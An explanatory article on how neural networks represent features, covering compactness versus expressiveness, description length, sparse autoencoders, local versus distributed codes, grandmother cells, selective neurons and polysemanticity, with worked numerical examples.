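# Compact versus expressive internal representations in neural networks

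## What makes an internal representation compact or expressive?

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the first list stands for a piece of text, and the last gives a probability for every possible next word. The lists in between are the network's internal representation of the text. Training shapes them indirectly, by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, until the outputs are good.

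An internal representation is expressive if it represents different inputs differently, so that later layers can treat them differently. It is compact if it uses limited resources. The two qualities compete because a representation with fewer resources can generally make fewer distinctions, but how strongly they compete depends on which resources are limited. A claim about compactness may be about the network itself or about a researcher's description of it, and a network that uses many resources can still have a short description.

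### Activations, features and dictionaries

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input, and the length of that list is the layer's width. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the width is 768, so each activation is a point in a space with 768 axes.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Interpretability researchers often model a feature as a direction in activation space, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts, each feature has a fixed vector, and a single number measures how strongly the feature is present in a given input. Multiply each vector by its number, add up the results, and the sum is the activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*,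 write this as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation, b a constant offset, dᵢ the direction of feature i (a vector of length one) and fᵢ the strength of feature i on this input.

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for such directions in a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One direction tracks Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) but 81% of the tokens on which the direction is active. No single neuron matches this direction, so anyone inspecting the network neuron by neuron would have missed it. The direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

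*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not a universal law. The word "feature" also has several meanings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses it for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, uses it for a single dimension of a layer's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists other uses, including a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary and a component of a circuit. Much of the confusion goes away if "feature" refers only to the property of the input, and the direction is treated as a model of how the network encodes that property.

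A dictionary is the set of basic parts used to build descriptions. For activations, the parts are the directions dᵢ, and a description of one activation lists which directions to add and how strongly. An entry that does not break down into other entries is a primitive, and the number of primitives is the dictionary size. The dictionary can be many times larger than the layer width because networks appear to fit more features into a layer than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether the entries exist in the network or only in the researcher's account of it, but similar features appeared in two separately trained models, which suggested to them that the features have some existence beyond the individual model.

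### Three kinds of compactness

A code can be compact because its descriptions are short. Description length measures this as the number of bits needed to state something in a given coding scheme.

A representation can also be compact because its dictionary of primitives is small, although this makes individual descriptions longer. A script with a sign for every word needs thousands of signs. The Latin alphabet needs only 26 letters, but most words take several letters to write.

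A representation can also be compact because it has few dimensions, as when a layer of 10 numbers performs the same function as a layer of 1,000. A researcher can't infer from the layer's width how many directions are needed to describe its activity.

Expressiveness is the number of distinctions a code preserves at a stated accuracy. The definition includes accuracy because a single number with unlimited decimals could distinguish infinitely many inputs. If later layers can distinguish only ten levels of any one number, two numbers can distinguish 10 × 10 = 100 inputs. One number could carry the same number of bits only if later layers could distinguish a hundred levels of it, so using fewer dimensions to carry the same information requires more precision.

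The same tension appears in research on the evolution of language. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, used simulated learners and laboratory experiments to argue that linguistic structure arises from a trade-off between learning, which favours languages that compress well, and communication, which favours languages that can express many meanings. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, describe how compression alone produces degenerate languages, which use one message for many meanings, while expressivity alone produces holistic languages, which give each meaning its own message with a form unrelated to the meaning's structure. A compositional language avoids both outcomes by building messages from reusable parts.

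### One hundred objects and two dictionaries

Take 100 objects, one for each combination of ten shapes and ten colours, and let all of them turn up equally often. A sender has to tell a receiver which object is on the table, and both hold the same dictionary. Pointing to one of n equally likely entries takes log₂(n) bits, because b binary digits distinguish 2ᵇ cases. (Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over many messages packed together.)

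Suppose a code must distinguish 100 objects, one for each combination of ten shapes and ten colours. A holistic dictionary has 100 names, and a message is one name, which takes log₂(100) = 6.64 bits. An attribute dictionary has 20 words, ten for shapes and ten for colours, and a message is two words, which takes 2 × log₂(20) = 8.64 bits. Both codes distinguish all 100 objects without error, so they are equally expressive, but the holistic code's messages are 2 bits shorter.

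But the receiver needs the dictionary before the first message arrives. If each entry takes 64 bits, the 100 names take 6,400 bits and the 20 attribute words take 1,280, a difference of 5,120 bits. Names save 2 bits per message, so they use fewer bits overall only if the exchange is longer than 2,560 messages.

| Dictionary | Storage (bits) | Bits per message | Total after 1,000 messages | Total after 10,000 messages |
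|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 names | 6,400 | 6.64 | 13,044 | 72,839 |
| 20 attribute words, any order | 1,280 | 8.64 | 9,924 | 87,719 |
| 20 attribute words, shape first | 1,280 | 6.64 | 7,924 | 67,719 |

The last row shows that a code can combine few primitives with short descriptions if it uses what the sender and receiver both know about the objects. Twenty words make 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs, four times as many as there are objects. Half of those pairs are useless because they consist of two shapes or two colours. The other half contains every object twice, as "square red" and as "red square". This fourfold excess adds log₂(4) = 2 bits to each message, which is the attribute code's only disadvantage. If the sender and receiver agree that the shape always comes first, each word is one of ten, and the message takes log₂(10) + log₂(10) = 6.64 bits. Messages are then as short as they are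 with the names, and the attribute dictionary still takes 5,120 fewer bits to store. The rule itself takes a few bits and has to be stated only once.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of attributes, because a dictionary of values needs one word for each value, while a dictionary of names needs one name for each combination of values. With six attributes of ten values each, that is 60 words (6 × 10) compared with a million names (10⁶). Shapes3D, one of the image collections on which Elberg and colleagues tested their method, has six factors and 480,000 combinations.

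Adding a dictionary entry for a combination can still save bits. Suppose that half of all messages concern the red square and that the other 99 objects share the remaining half equally. Giving the frequent words "red" and "square" short codewords reduces the attribute dictionary's average to 4.87 bits per message. With a 21st entry for the red square, one bit indicates whether the object is the red square, and shape and colour follow, at 6.64 bits, only if it is not. The average is then 4.32 bits, a saving of 0.55 bits per message, so the total saving exceeds the 64 bits of extra storage after 117 messages. The new entry would save nothing if red things and square things were both common but independent of each other, because the short codewords would already provide all the available saving.

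Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compared two dictionaries for describing two yes-or-no properties, A and B. One dictionary has an entry for each property. The other has three entries that never occur together: A without B, B without A, and both at once. The three-entry dictionary always needs fewer active entries per description. It needs fewer bits only if A and B are correlated strongly enough, so the dictionary with fewer active entries can require more bits.

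Programmers face the same choice when they decide whether to turn a block of code into a function. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its main illustration. If a block occurs once in each of two programs, defining a function for it shortens neither program. If the programs are combined, though, it may be worth putting the block in a shared library. Whether a part is worth adding to the dictionary therefore depends on how much material the dictionary is used to encode.

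Short messages alone would not have produced attribute words. *Linguistic Structure from a Bottleneck on Sequential Information Processing* (2024) notes that optimal codes such as Huffman coding, which assigns short codewords to frequent items, generally lack systematic structure. In the example, the only pressure towards reusable parts comes from the 64 bits per entry.

### Description length and tolerated error

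Adding up storage and messages is an instance of the minimum description length (MDL) principle. It prefers the model that makes the following total shortest:

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M. L(D | M) (read "L of D given M") is the number of bits needed to describe the data D to someone who already has the model. In the example, D is the sequence of objects, and M is the dictionary and its rules. L(M) is then the number of bits needed to store the dictionary, which happens once, and L(D | M) is the number needed to point to its entries, which happens with every message.

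The minimum description length principle treats any regularity in data as a way to describe the data briefly. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares a sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 with one from 10,000 coin tosses. A one-line program prints the repeating sequence, while the shortest program for the coin tosses almost certainly has to contain them in full. He illustrates the trade-off by fitting a curve through n points. A polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through all of them but has many coefficients to state. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to correct. The combined description of the curve and its errors is shortest somewhere in between. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the model term (here, the coefficients) as a penalty, so parameters that take more bits to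 describe must bring a correspondingly larger reduction in the data term (the errors).

In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) count the bits needed to describe a network's activations in the same way, and divide the total into four parts. These are the language (which sequences of symbols are likely), the sentences themselves (one for each activation), the semantics (the function that turns a sentence back into a vector), and a correction for that function's errors. In the shapes and colours example, "shape first" belongs to the language and the stored entries belong to the semantics, while the correction is zero because every message identifies its object exactly. On their definition, a representation is compositional when it takes many bits to describe in total but few once the sentences are known, so that a simple function of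 parts generates something rich.

The weak point of the two-part formula is L(M). Grünwald concedes that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, which could make the procedure arbitrary. If each entry took 640 bits instead of 64, for example, it would take 25,600 messages for the names to save as many bits as their entries use. One remedy is to define description length as the length of the shortest program that prints the data, the Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of programming language then changes the result by at most a constant, but that constant may matter for small data sets, and no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Practical work therefore uses restricted coding schemes, and a network's description length always depends on the scheme. Choosing a scheme for a neural network includes deciding how many digits of each parameter to encode,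 and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that this decision itself shifts the trade-off.

Rate-distortion theory extends this accounting to codes that allow some error. It looks for the code that uses the fewest bits while keeping a chosen measure of distortion within a set limit. Suppose the receiver can tolerate confusing neighbouring colours, so that the ten colours collapse into five pairs. The dictionary then needs 15 words instead of 20, and each message takes log₂(50) = 5.64 bits, one fewer than before. In exchange, the code distinguishes only 50 messages instead of 100. Some error is unavoidable with activations because they are continuous numbers, and specifying them exactly would take infinitely many bits.

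*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the MDL formula to descriptions of networks and interprets its two terms as complexity and faithfulness. Complexity is the length of the explanation. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the network computes, measured by the bits needed to correct it. A statistician with noisy data has to balance the two terms, but an interpretability researcher has the whole network, without noise, and can set a limit on the error first and then look for the simplest explanation within that limit.

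*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares dictionaries in this way on activations from the image model DINOv3. At a fixed distortion of 0.2, a dictionary of small blocks of directions needed fewer bits than a dictionary of single directions, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. This is some evidence that some of the network's features occupy more than one direction, but it is not proof, because it measures the researcher's encoding of the activations at only one level of distortion.

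### The sparse autoencoder

Interpretability researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a dictionary for a network's activations. An autoencoder is a small network that reproduces its input after passing it through an intermediate code. *Position* recounts that a classic use of autoencoders was compression, where the code has far fewer numbers than the input. An SAE's code may have more numbers than the input, but only a few of them can be nonzero at a time, so the code is compact in its number of active entries rather than its number of dimensions.

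Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, state the standard form. An encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder turns z into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training determines the matrices W and the offsets b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the n numbers in z is a latent. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, with one direction per latent, so n is the dictionary size. Many papers call n the width of the autoencoder, which is easy to confuse with layer width. L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per input, and a lower L0 means a sparser code. These equations don't guarantee that a given latent corresponds to a feature of the network, so establishing that requires further tests.

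Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The standard loss for training a sparse autoencoder has two terms. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation, and the sparsity penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, multiplied by a constant λ. Raising λ gives sparser codes and larger errors. The penalty uses this sum because L0, the number of active latents, changes in jumps and so can't be minimised directly by gradient descent. Gao and colleagues point out that the penalty biases all active latents towards zero. They adopt TopK, a variant from earlier work by Makhzani and Frey, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. They used it to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The two-term loss is still used, for instance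 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

Ayonrinde and colleagues connect the autoencoder to description length by treating it as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a code z for every activation. If B is the number of bits needed to state the strength of one active latent, the cost per activation is at most about

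L0 × (B + log₂ n)

because each active latent needs log₂ n bits to say which one it is and B bits to say how strong. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with n = 25,000, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, that makes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. This is the pointing cost. For the storage cost, each of the 25,000 directions consists of 768 numbers, and at 7 bits per number the dictionary takes about 134 million bits. Spread over a billion tokens, that comes to 0.13 bits per token. So Ayonrinde and colleagues can neglect storage when the data set is large, and dictionary size then enters only through log₂ n, which is how description length can help to choose it. A person who wants to understand the entries gets no such discount, since each one takes effort to interpret however many tokens it serves.

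The SAE loss penalizes only reconstruction error and latent activity. The researcher fixes the number of latents, n, in advance, and the loss ignores the extra storage that a larger dictionary needs. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space but would have no structure at all.

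In *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, Zhao, Tang and Li (2026) use an objective that penalizes dictionary use as well as error and lack of sparsity. The penalty on dictionary use is the sum, over all entries, of the largest coefficient each entry reaches on any sample. An unused entry adds nothing to this penalty, but an entry used by one sample adds as much as an entry that reaches the same peak on a thousand samples, so a rarely used entry has to reduce the error by more per use to remain in use. In their tests on small image patches, with 128 entries available, use was concentrated on a smaller part of the dictionary than under an ordinary sparsity penalty.

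A dictionary that takes fewer bits to describe is not always easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to pick the best autoencoder by the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but this total did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed to them. Runs with hundreds of active features per input and low error could have a lower total than sparser runs with higher error. Differences in error may explain part of this, and Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude them by comparing only autoencoders whose loss stays below a set tolerance. They also require that a person be able to understand each entry without reference to the others, which a low bit count does not guarantee. A dictionary of 25,000 entries has more than 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to check for interactions.

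## What does each of the local, sparse and distributed codes gain and lose?

A sparse autoencoder gives a researcher's description of a layer. The layer's own code is the activity of its units (in an artificial network, its neurons). Researchers have argued since at least the 1980s about how many units should be active for each item a network represents.

In a local code, each item has its own unit. In a sparse code, each item turns on a few units out of many, and each unit helps represent many items. In a dense distributed code, a pattern of activity across most or all of the units represents each item. Psychologists usually count sparse codes as distributed too, because the items share units.

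The same units can be a local code for one set of items and a distributed code for another. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, give the example of a model of reading that has one unit for each letter in each position. These units are a local code for letters but a distributed code for words, since "time" activates four of them and each of those four is also used in other words.

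### One hundred units

With 100 units that can only be on or off, a local code can distinguish 100 items. A sparse code that turns on exactly five units for each item can distinguish (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520 items, and a distributed code that can use any pattern can distinguish 2¹⁰⁰.

| Code | Units on per item | Items | Bits | Units that two random items share |
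|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Sparse | 5 | 75,287,520 | 26.2 | 0.25 on average |
| Dense | about 50 | 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) | 100 | 25 on average |

The local code holds so little because a unit that is almost always off carries almost no information. A unit that is on with probability p carries at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit if it is on half the time, 0.29 bits if it is on 5% of the time and 0.08 bits if it is on 1% of the time. All three codes have 100 dimensions, so the dense code is the most compact in dimensions per item, while the local code is the most compact in active units.

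Codes also differ in how easily later layers can use them. A later unit typically adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and responds if the sum passes a threshold. With a local code, the unit needs only one connection to detect an item, and adding connections lets it respond to any set of items. With the sparse code, it needs connections from the item's five units. An unrelated item usually turns on none of the five, so the threshold can be as low as three or four, which lets the unit detect the item even when part of its pattern is missing. Detecting one dense pattern takes connections from all 100 units, and an item that differs in one unit produces a sum only one step lower.

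Local codes also cope best with several items at once, because the units for all of them can simply be on together. Two items in the sparse code turn on up to ten units, and ten units contain 252 different patterns of five. If all 75 million patterns stood for something, there would be no telling which two items were present. If only 10,000 randomly chosen patterns are in use, the expected number of false matches is 10,000 × 252 / 75,287,520, or about 0.03. The sparse code can therefore hold several items at once as long as most of its capacity stays unused. Two dense patterns on top of each other turn on about 75 units, and 2⁷⁵ patterns fit inside those. Psychologists call this kind of ambiguous blend the superposition catastrophe. (The name is unfortunate here, since the problem is several items at one moment, not more features than dimensions.)

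Overlap also determines how much learning about one item affects the others. Suppose a network learns about an item by changing the outgoing connections of that item's active units, all by the same amount. In a local code, this affects no other item. In the sparse code, an item that shares three of the five active units gets three fifths of the change, and an unrelated item gets a twentieth on average. In the dense code, even an unrelated item gets about half, so training has to find changes that cancel out for the other items.

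If one unit fails, the local code loses one item completely and the other 99 are unaffected. In the sparse code, a twentieth of the items each lose a fifth of their active units. In the dense code, every item loses a hundredth of its pattern, which does little harm unless nearly all the possible patterns are in use.

### The argument for distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) presents automatic generalisation as one of the most interesting properties of shared units. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on the units that represent chimpanzees. If the pattern for gorillas is similar, the network will also output that gorillas like onions, though less strongly. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections undo the change on the units that all apes share and leave it on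 the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. With one unit per animal, the network needs an extra mechanism to generalise this way, such as activity that spreads between related units.

Local codes also make new concepts hard to add, because a spare unit with the right connections has to exist already. Among a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one is connected to all of six particular units is one in a million. A distributed code only needs a new pattern over the existing units.

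Hinton and colleagues then showed that broadly tuned units can locate a feature more accurately than narrowly tuned ones, which they call coarse coding. Give each unit a circular zone on a surface, and let it be on whenever a dot lies inside. As the dot moves along a line, the pattern changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so the number of edges measures the accuracy. Larger zones overlap more and put more edges in the dot's way. For a feature with k continuous properties, n units and zones of radius r, the accuracy is proportional to

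n × rᵏ⁻¹

When n units use coarse coding to represent a feature with k properties, accuracy grows as the (k − 1)th power of the radius of each unit's zone. An edge in three-dimensional space has six properties, so doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. With one unit per non-overlapping zone, accuracy is proportional only to the kth root of n. The gain from coarse coding disappears when several features crowd into the same zone. Coarse coding also needs neighbouring features to have similar effects on later layers, since they turn on nearly the same units.

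Word meanings seem to be a bad case for shared units, since words with similar spellings can mean unrelated things. Hinton and colleagues calculated how bad. Let each word turn on u intermediate units, and let each unit serve w words and support every element of meaning that occurs in any of them. An element becomes active only if all u units support it. If a proportion p of words contain a given element, the chance that it becomes active for a word that does not contain it is

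f = (1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

With p = 0.01, w = 40 and u = 10, that chance is about 0.000013, and a thousand words need only 250 intermediate units instead of 1,000. Each word turns on 10 of the 250, so this is a sparse code. It works well here because any one element of meaning is rare.

They also trained a small network to map 20 words to random meanings through 20 intermediate units. That was enough units for a local code, with one unit per word, but training produced a distributed code, and the network got 99.9% of its answers right. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, and no word was lost entirely. Of 140 errors in 10,000 such tests, 83 gave exactly the meaning of another word. When the researchers added noise to the connections, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining on some of the words also improved accuracy on the words left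 out, which would not happen if each word had its own unit.

Building items from shared parts has a drawback that the chapter calls the binding problem. If one group of units represents colour and another represents shape, a red square next to a blue circle turns on the same four units as a red circle next to a blue square. Even with one object at a time, no single threshold unit reading these four can respond to red squares and blue circles but not to the other two combinations. If its weights are r, b, s and c (for red, blue, square and circle) and its threshold is t, it would need r + s > t and b + c > t, so r + b + s + c > 2t. It would also need r + c ≤ t and b + s ≤ t, so r + b + s + c ≤ 2t, which contradicts the first result. Units that respond to combinations solve the problem, and all the units in a local code are of this kind.

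### Sparse codes for natural images

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started from a conjecture about the data. Any natural image, they proposed, needs only a few descriptors out of a large set. They wrote an image patch I as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and minimised

E = ‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

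Here σ is a scaling constant, and S is a function such as log(1 + x²) that penalizes many moderate strengths more than a few large ones. A sparse autoencoder's loss has the same two parts.

They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest, using about 400,000 presentations. Most of the patterns became small, oriented and specific to one scale, much like the receptive fields (the parts of the image to which each cell responds) of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch, and most of them don't resemble the receptive field of any known cell. Training also lowered the average entropy of the patterns' strengths from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with an error of 10% of the image variance.

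The 192 patterns describe patches of 256 pixels, so the code is compact mainly because few patterns are strongly active, and less because it has fewer dimensions. The result is good evidence that sparsity can recover structure in the data, but weaker evidence about the brain. The learned patterns were about 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and Olshausen and Field did not explain direction selectivity or any later stage of vision.

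### Grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a neuron that responds only to one person or thing, such as one's grandmother. Zimmer (2009), in *Can a Single Neuron Tell Halle Berry From Grandma Esther?*, traces the idea to a story that Jerry Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students about four decades earlier. Neuroscientists mostly used the term to mock local codes. Then, in 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston or Halle Berry and to hardly anything else they tried.

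The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) that findings of this kind fit theories with a dedicated unit for each familiar word, face or object. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he complains that critics attack a version nobody holds, in which neurons are reserved for faces that no one has seen yet. He also allows a unit to respond weakly to similar things, as the unit for "blue" might when someone reads "blur". His test is whether the neuron "codes for more than one thing".

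Plaut and McClelland object that no experiment can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. They cite an estimate, based on recordings from the region where the Aniston neuron was found, that each neuron there responds to between 0.2% and 1% of distinct stimuli. Suppose a neuron responds to 0.2% of all objects, and a researcher who already knows one of them tries 100 others at random. The chance that the neuron responds to none of the 100 is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%. If there are 50,000 objects, the neuron responds to 100 of them but will probably look like a grandmother cell in this test. When a neuron responds to none of 100 random objects, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that it responds to less than about 3% of all objects.

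Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, describe a model in which 1,000 neurons store memories of people. The neurons form 50 groups of 20, one group for each property of a person, and each neuron responds to about 5% of people. If a test included fewer than 10 or 20 people, many neurons would respond to only one of them, even though the memory is fully distributed.

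Collins and Jin defend grandmother cells. The usual argument against them is capacity, since N neurons can represent only N items with a local code but up to 2ᴺ with a distributed one. Collins and Jin reply that this argument applies to the input, which has to represent any possible scene. A memory only has to recognise the scenes it has stored, and its capacity is limited by the number of connections, which a local code can use efficiently. They also think the estimate that each neuron responds to many objects is wrong because it treats all neurons as one population. When they allow for two populations, fewer than 5% of the detected cells belong to a distributed code, and the rest respond rarely enough to distinguish 100,000 categories or more. This result is consistent with grandmother cells, but it extrapolates from a small sample and depends on assumptions about how many silent neurons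 the experiments missed.

Part of the disagreement is about what a local code is supposed to explain. Bowers, Martin and Gale argue in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* that the issue is how the visual system identifies familiar things, so evidence that many neurons respond to an image does not settle it. Thomas and French, in *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing*, accept that very selective neurons exist but argue that such a neuron may have no causal role in what the system does. To test this, researchers would have to change the neuron's activity and see what happens, because recording its responses can't establish a causal role, however many pictures they use.

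### Composition and superposition

The literature often credits distributed codes with generalisation and high capacity. Olah (2023), an Anthropic researcher, argues in the informal note *Distributed Representations* that these advantages come from two competing strategies.

Four shapes in four colours make 16 possible objects. A local code uses 16 neurons, one for each object. A code with one neuron for each shape and one for each colour uses eight, and turns on two of them for each object. Olah calls this composition because the pattern consists of meaningful parts. A dense code, which is superposition at its maximum, numbers the objects in binary and needs only four neurons, but a neuron in that code need not stand for any shape or colour.

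Composition produces the generalisation in the chimpanzee example, where part of the pattern means "ape" and what the network learns about that part applies to all apes. If the animals were coded as arbitrary binary numbers, the network would generalise to whichever animals happened to have similar numbers. Superposition produces the capacity. A network can use the 2ᵐ patterns of m on-off neurons to represent either m features that occur in any combination or 2ᵐ items that never occur together, but not both. Retrieving items in maximal superposition also requires a non-linear step, because a weighted sum can't pick out most of the colours or shapes.

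Mixed codes are possible when features are sparse. If most combinations of features rarely occur, the code can reuse the patterns that would have represented them. In Olah's example, neurons A and B together represent green, and neurons D and E together represent square. Each neuron helps to represent several colours or several shapes, but any colour can still be combined with any shape.

The distinction matters when looking for features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of neurons fitted to predict a label. In the local code, a probe for "red" succeeds by adding up the four neurons for red objects. Olah doubts that such a network should count as having a feature for red, since each neuron represents a whole object. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not which parts make up the code.

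### Polysemantic neurons without overlap

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that networks often pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron, and calls this polysemanticity. It can come from superposition or from a simple rotation, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with strengths a and b. If the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron tracks one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activities become

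neuron 1 = 0.71a − 0.71b

neuron 2 = 0.71a + 0.71b

Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The directions are still perpendicular, because their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Adding the two activities and multiplying by 0.71 gives back a exactly, with no interference (false signal) from b. The layer has two features and two dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. Olah mentions rotation as a third, trivial sense in which a code can be distributed, since it leaves the geometry unchanged.

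Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* also distinguishes between feature directions not lining up with neurons and feature directions not being perpendicular to each other. Only the second involves interference. The first implies the second if no direction has a negative component, because two directions that share a neuron then have a positive dot product.

### Selective neurons in artificial networks

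Artificial networks avoid some of the problems of brain recordings, because researchers can record every unit and test it on far more inputs. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) tested networks on all the patterns they had to classify. The patterns were 500-bit strings in ten classes. Strings in the same class shared a block of 50 ones, and their other bits were random. A hidden unit counted as a local code if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for the other classes.

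Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units met this standard. Local codes became rarer when the researchers damaged the shared block, and vanished once about 40% of it was switched off. They were also rare when the output layer had one unit per class, which suggests that a network doesn't build many local codes if it already has one at the output. Dropout, a training method that randomly disables units, increased the average number of local codes from 18 without dropout to 74 at a rate of 90%. At the usual rates of 20% and 50% the averages were 16 and 21, so the effect appears mainly at very high dropout rates. Training can therefore produce local codes that nobody designed into the network. But these networks could use the shared block as a shortcut, and natural data may not offer one.

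Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They recorded the responses of about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers to the 721,536 images it classified correctly. None of the units was a local code for an object class. Earlier researchers had reported "object detectors" in the same kind of network because they measured the units' selectivity differently.

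Measures of selectivity can differ widely for the same unit, as they do for the AlexNet unit fc6.1199. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98, well above the 0.75 that earlier work required of an object detector. A measure that compares its average activation for monarchs with its average for everything else gives 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. But the data contain 1,241 monarch images, so the top 60 include only 5% of them, and 72 monarchs do not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also found the threshold that best separates monarchs from other images, and more than 99% of the images above it are not monarchs.

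These results are compatible because monarchs are rare in the data. A threshold that only a tenth of the other images pass still lets through about 72,000 of them, compared with at most 1,241 monarchs. Precision describes only the unit's highest activations, but later layers receive all of them, high and low. For another unit, conv5.183, people who saw computer-generated images that strongly activate it answered "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

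Gale and colleagues suggest that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown visual feature that is more common in monarch butterflies than elsewhere. If so, the unit could be perfectly selective for that feature and still score poorly on every test for butterflies. The study shows that these hidden units are poor detectors of the classes people had named, but they could still be good detectors of other features.

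Earlier work by Bowers and colleagues found a different result in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Some units responded to one letter or word without any overlap, but only when the network had to recall several words in a row. Gale and colleagues say this supports the idea that local codes solve the problem of holding several items at once, but note that those networks were very small compared with AlexNet.

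Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) studied TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables. They gave it data on emergency patients and four outcomes to predict, and used diagnostic codes as concepts. For each concept, they ranked the model's 2,304 neurons by how much information their activity carries about it. A neuron's surprisal for a concept is high if few neurons carry as much information about that concept. Its selectivity for the concept is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts, so a neuron with a selectivity of 1 would stand out for only one concept.

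Most neurons were neither salient nor selective. The highest selectivity was 0.73, in a neuron associated with congenital malformations when the model predicted transfer to intensive care. The best neurons for two of the four outcomes passed a significance test. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found moderately selective neurons but no grandmother cells. Here too, a neuron can score high on one measure and low on another. For the outcome that combines several critical events, the best neuron carried more information about transport accidents than any other neuron in the model, and so had the maximum surprisal of 7.74, but its selectivity was only 0.30.

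A selectivity of 0.73 also depends on the list of concepts, since a shorter list tends to give higher values. The significance test assumes that neurons are independent of each other and that concepts are too, which isn't true of a layered network or a hierarchy of diagnoses. The search also covers only single neurons, so a concept represented along a direction rotated away from the individual neurons' axes would score poorly on every neuron, even if one weighted sum of neurons could read it out perfectly.

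## Why do networks store more features than they have dimensions?

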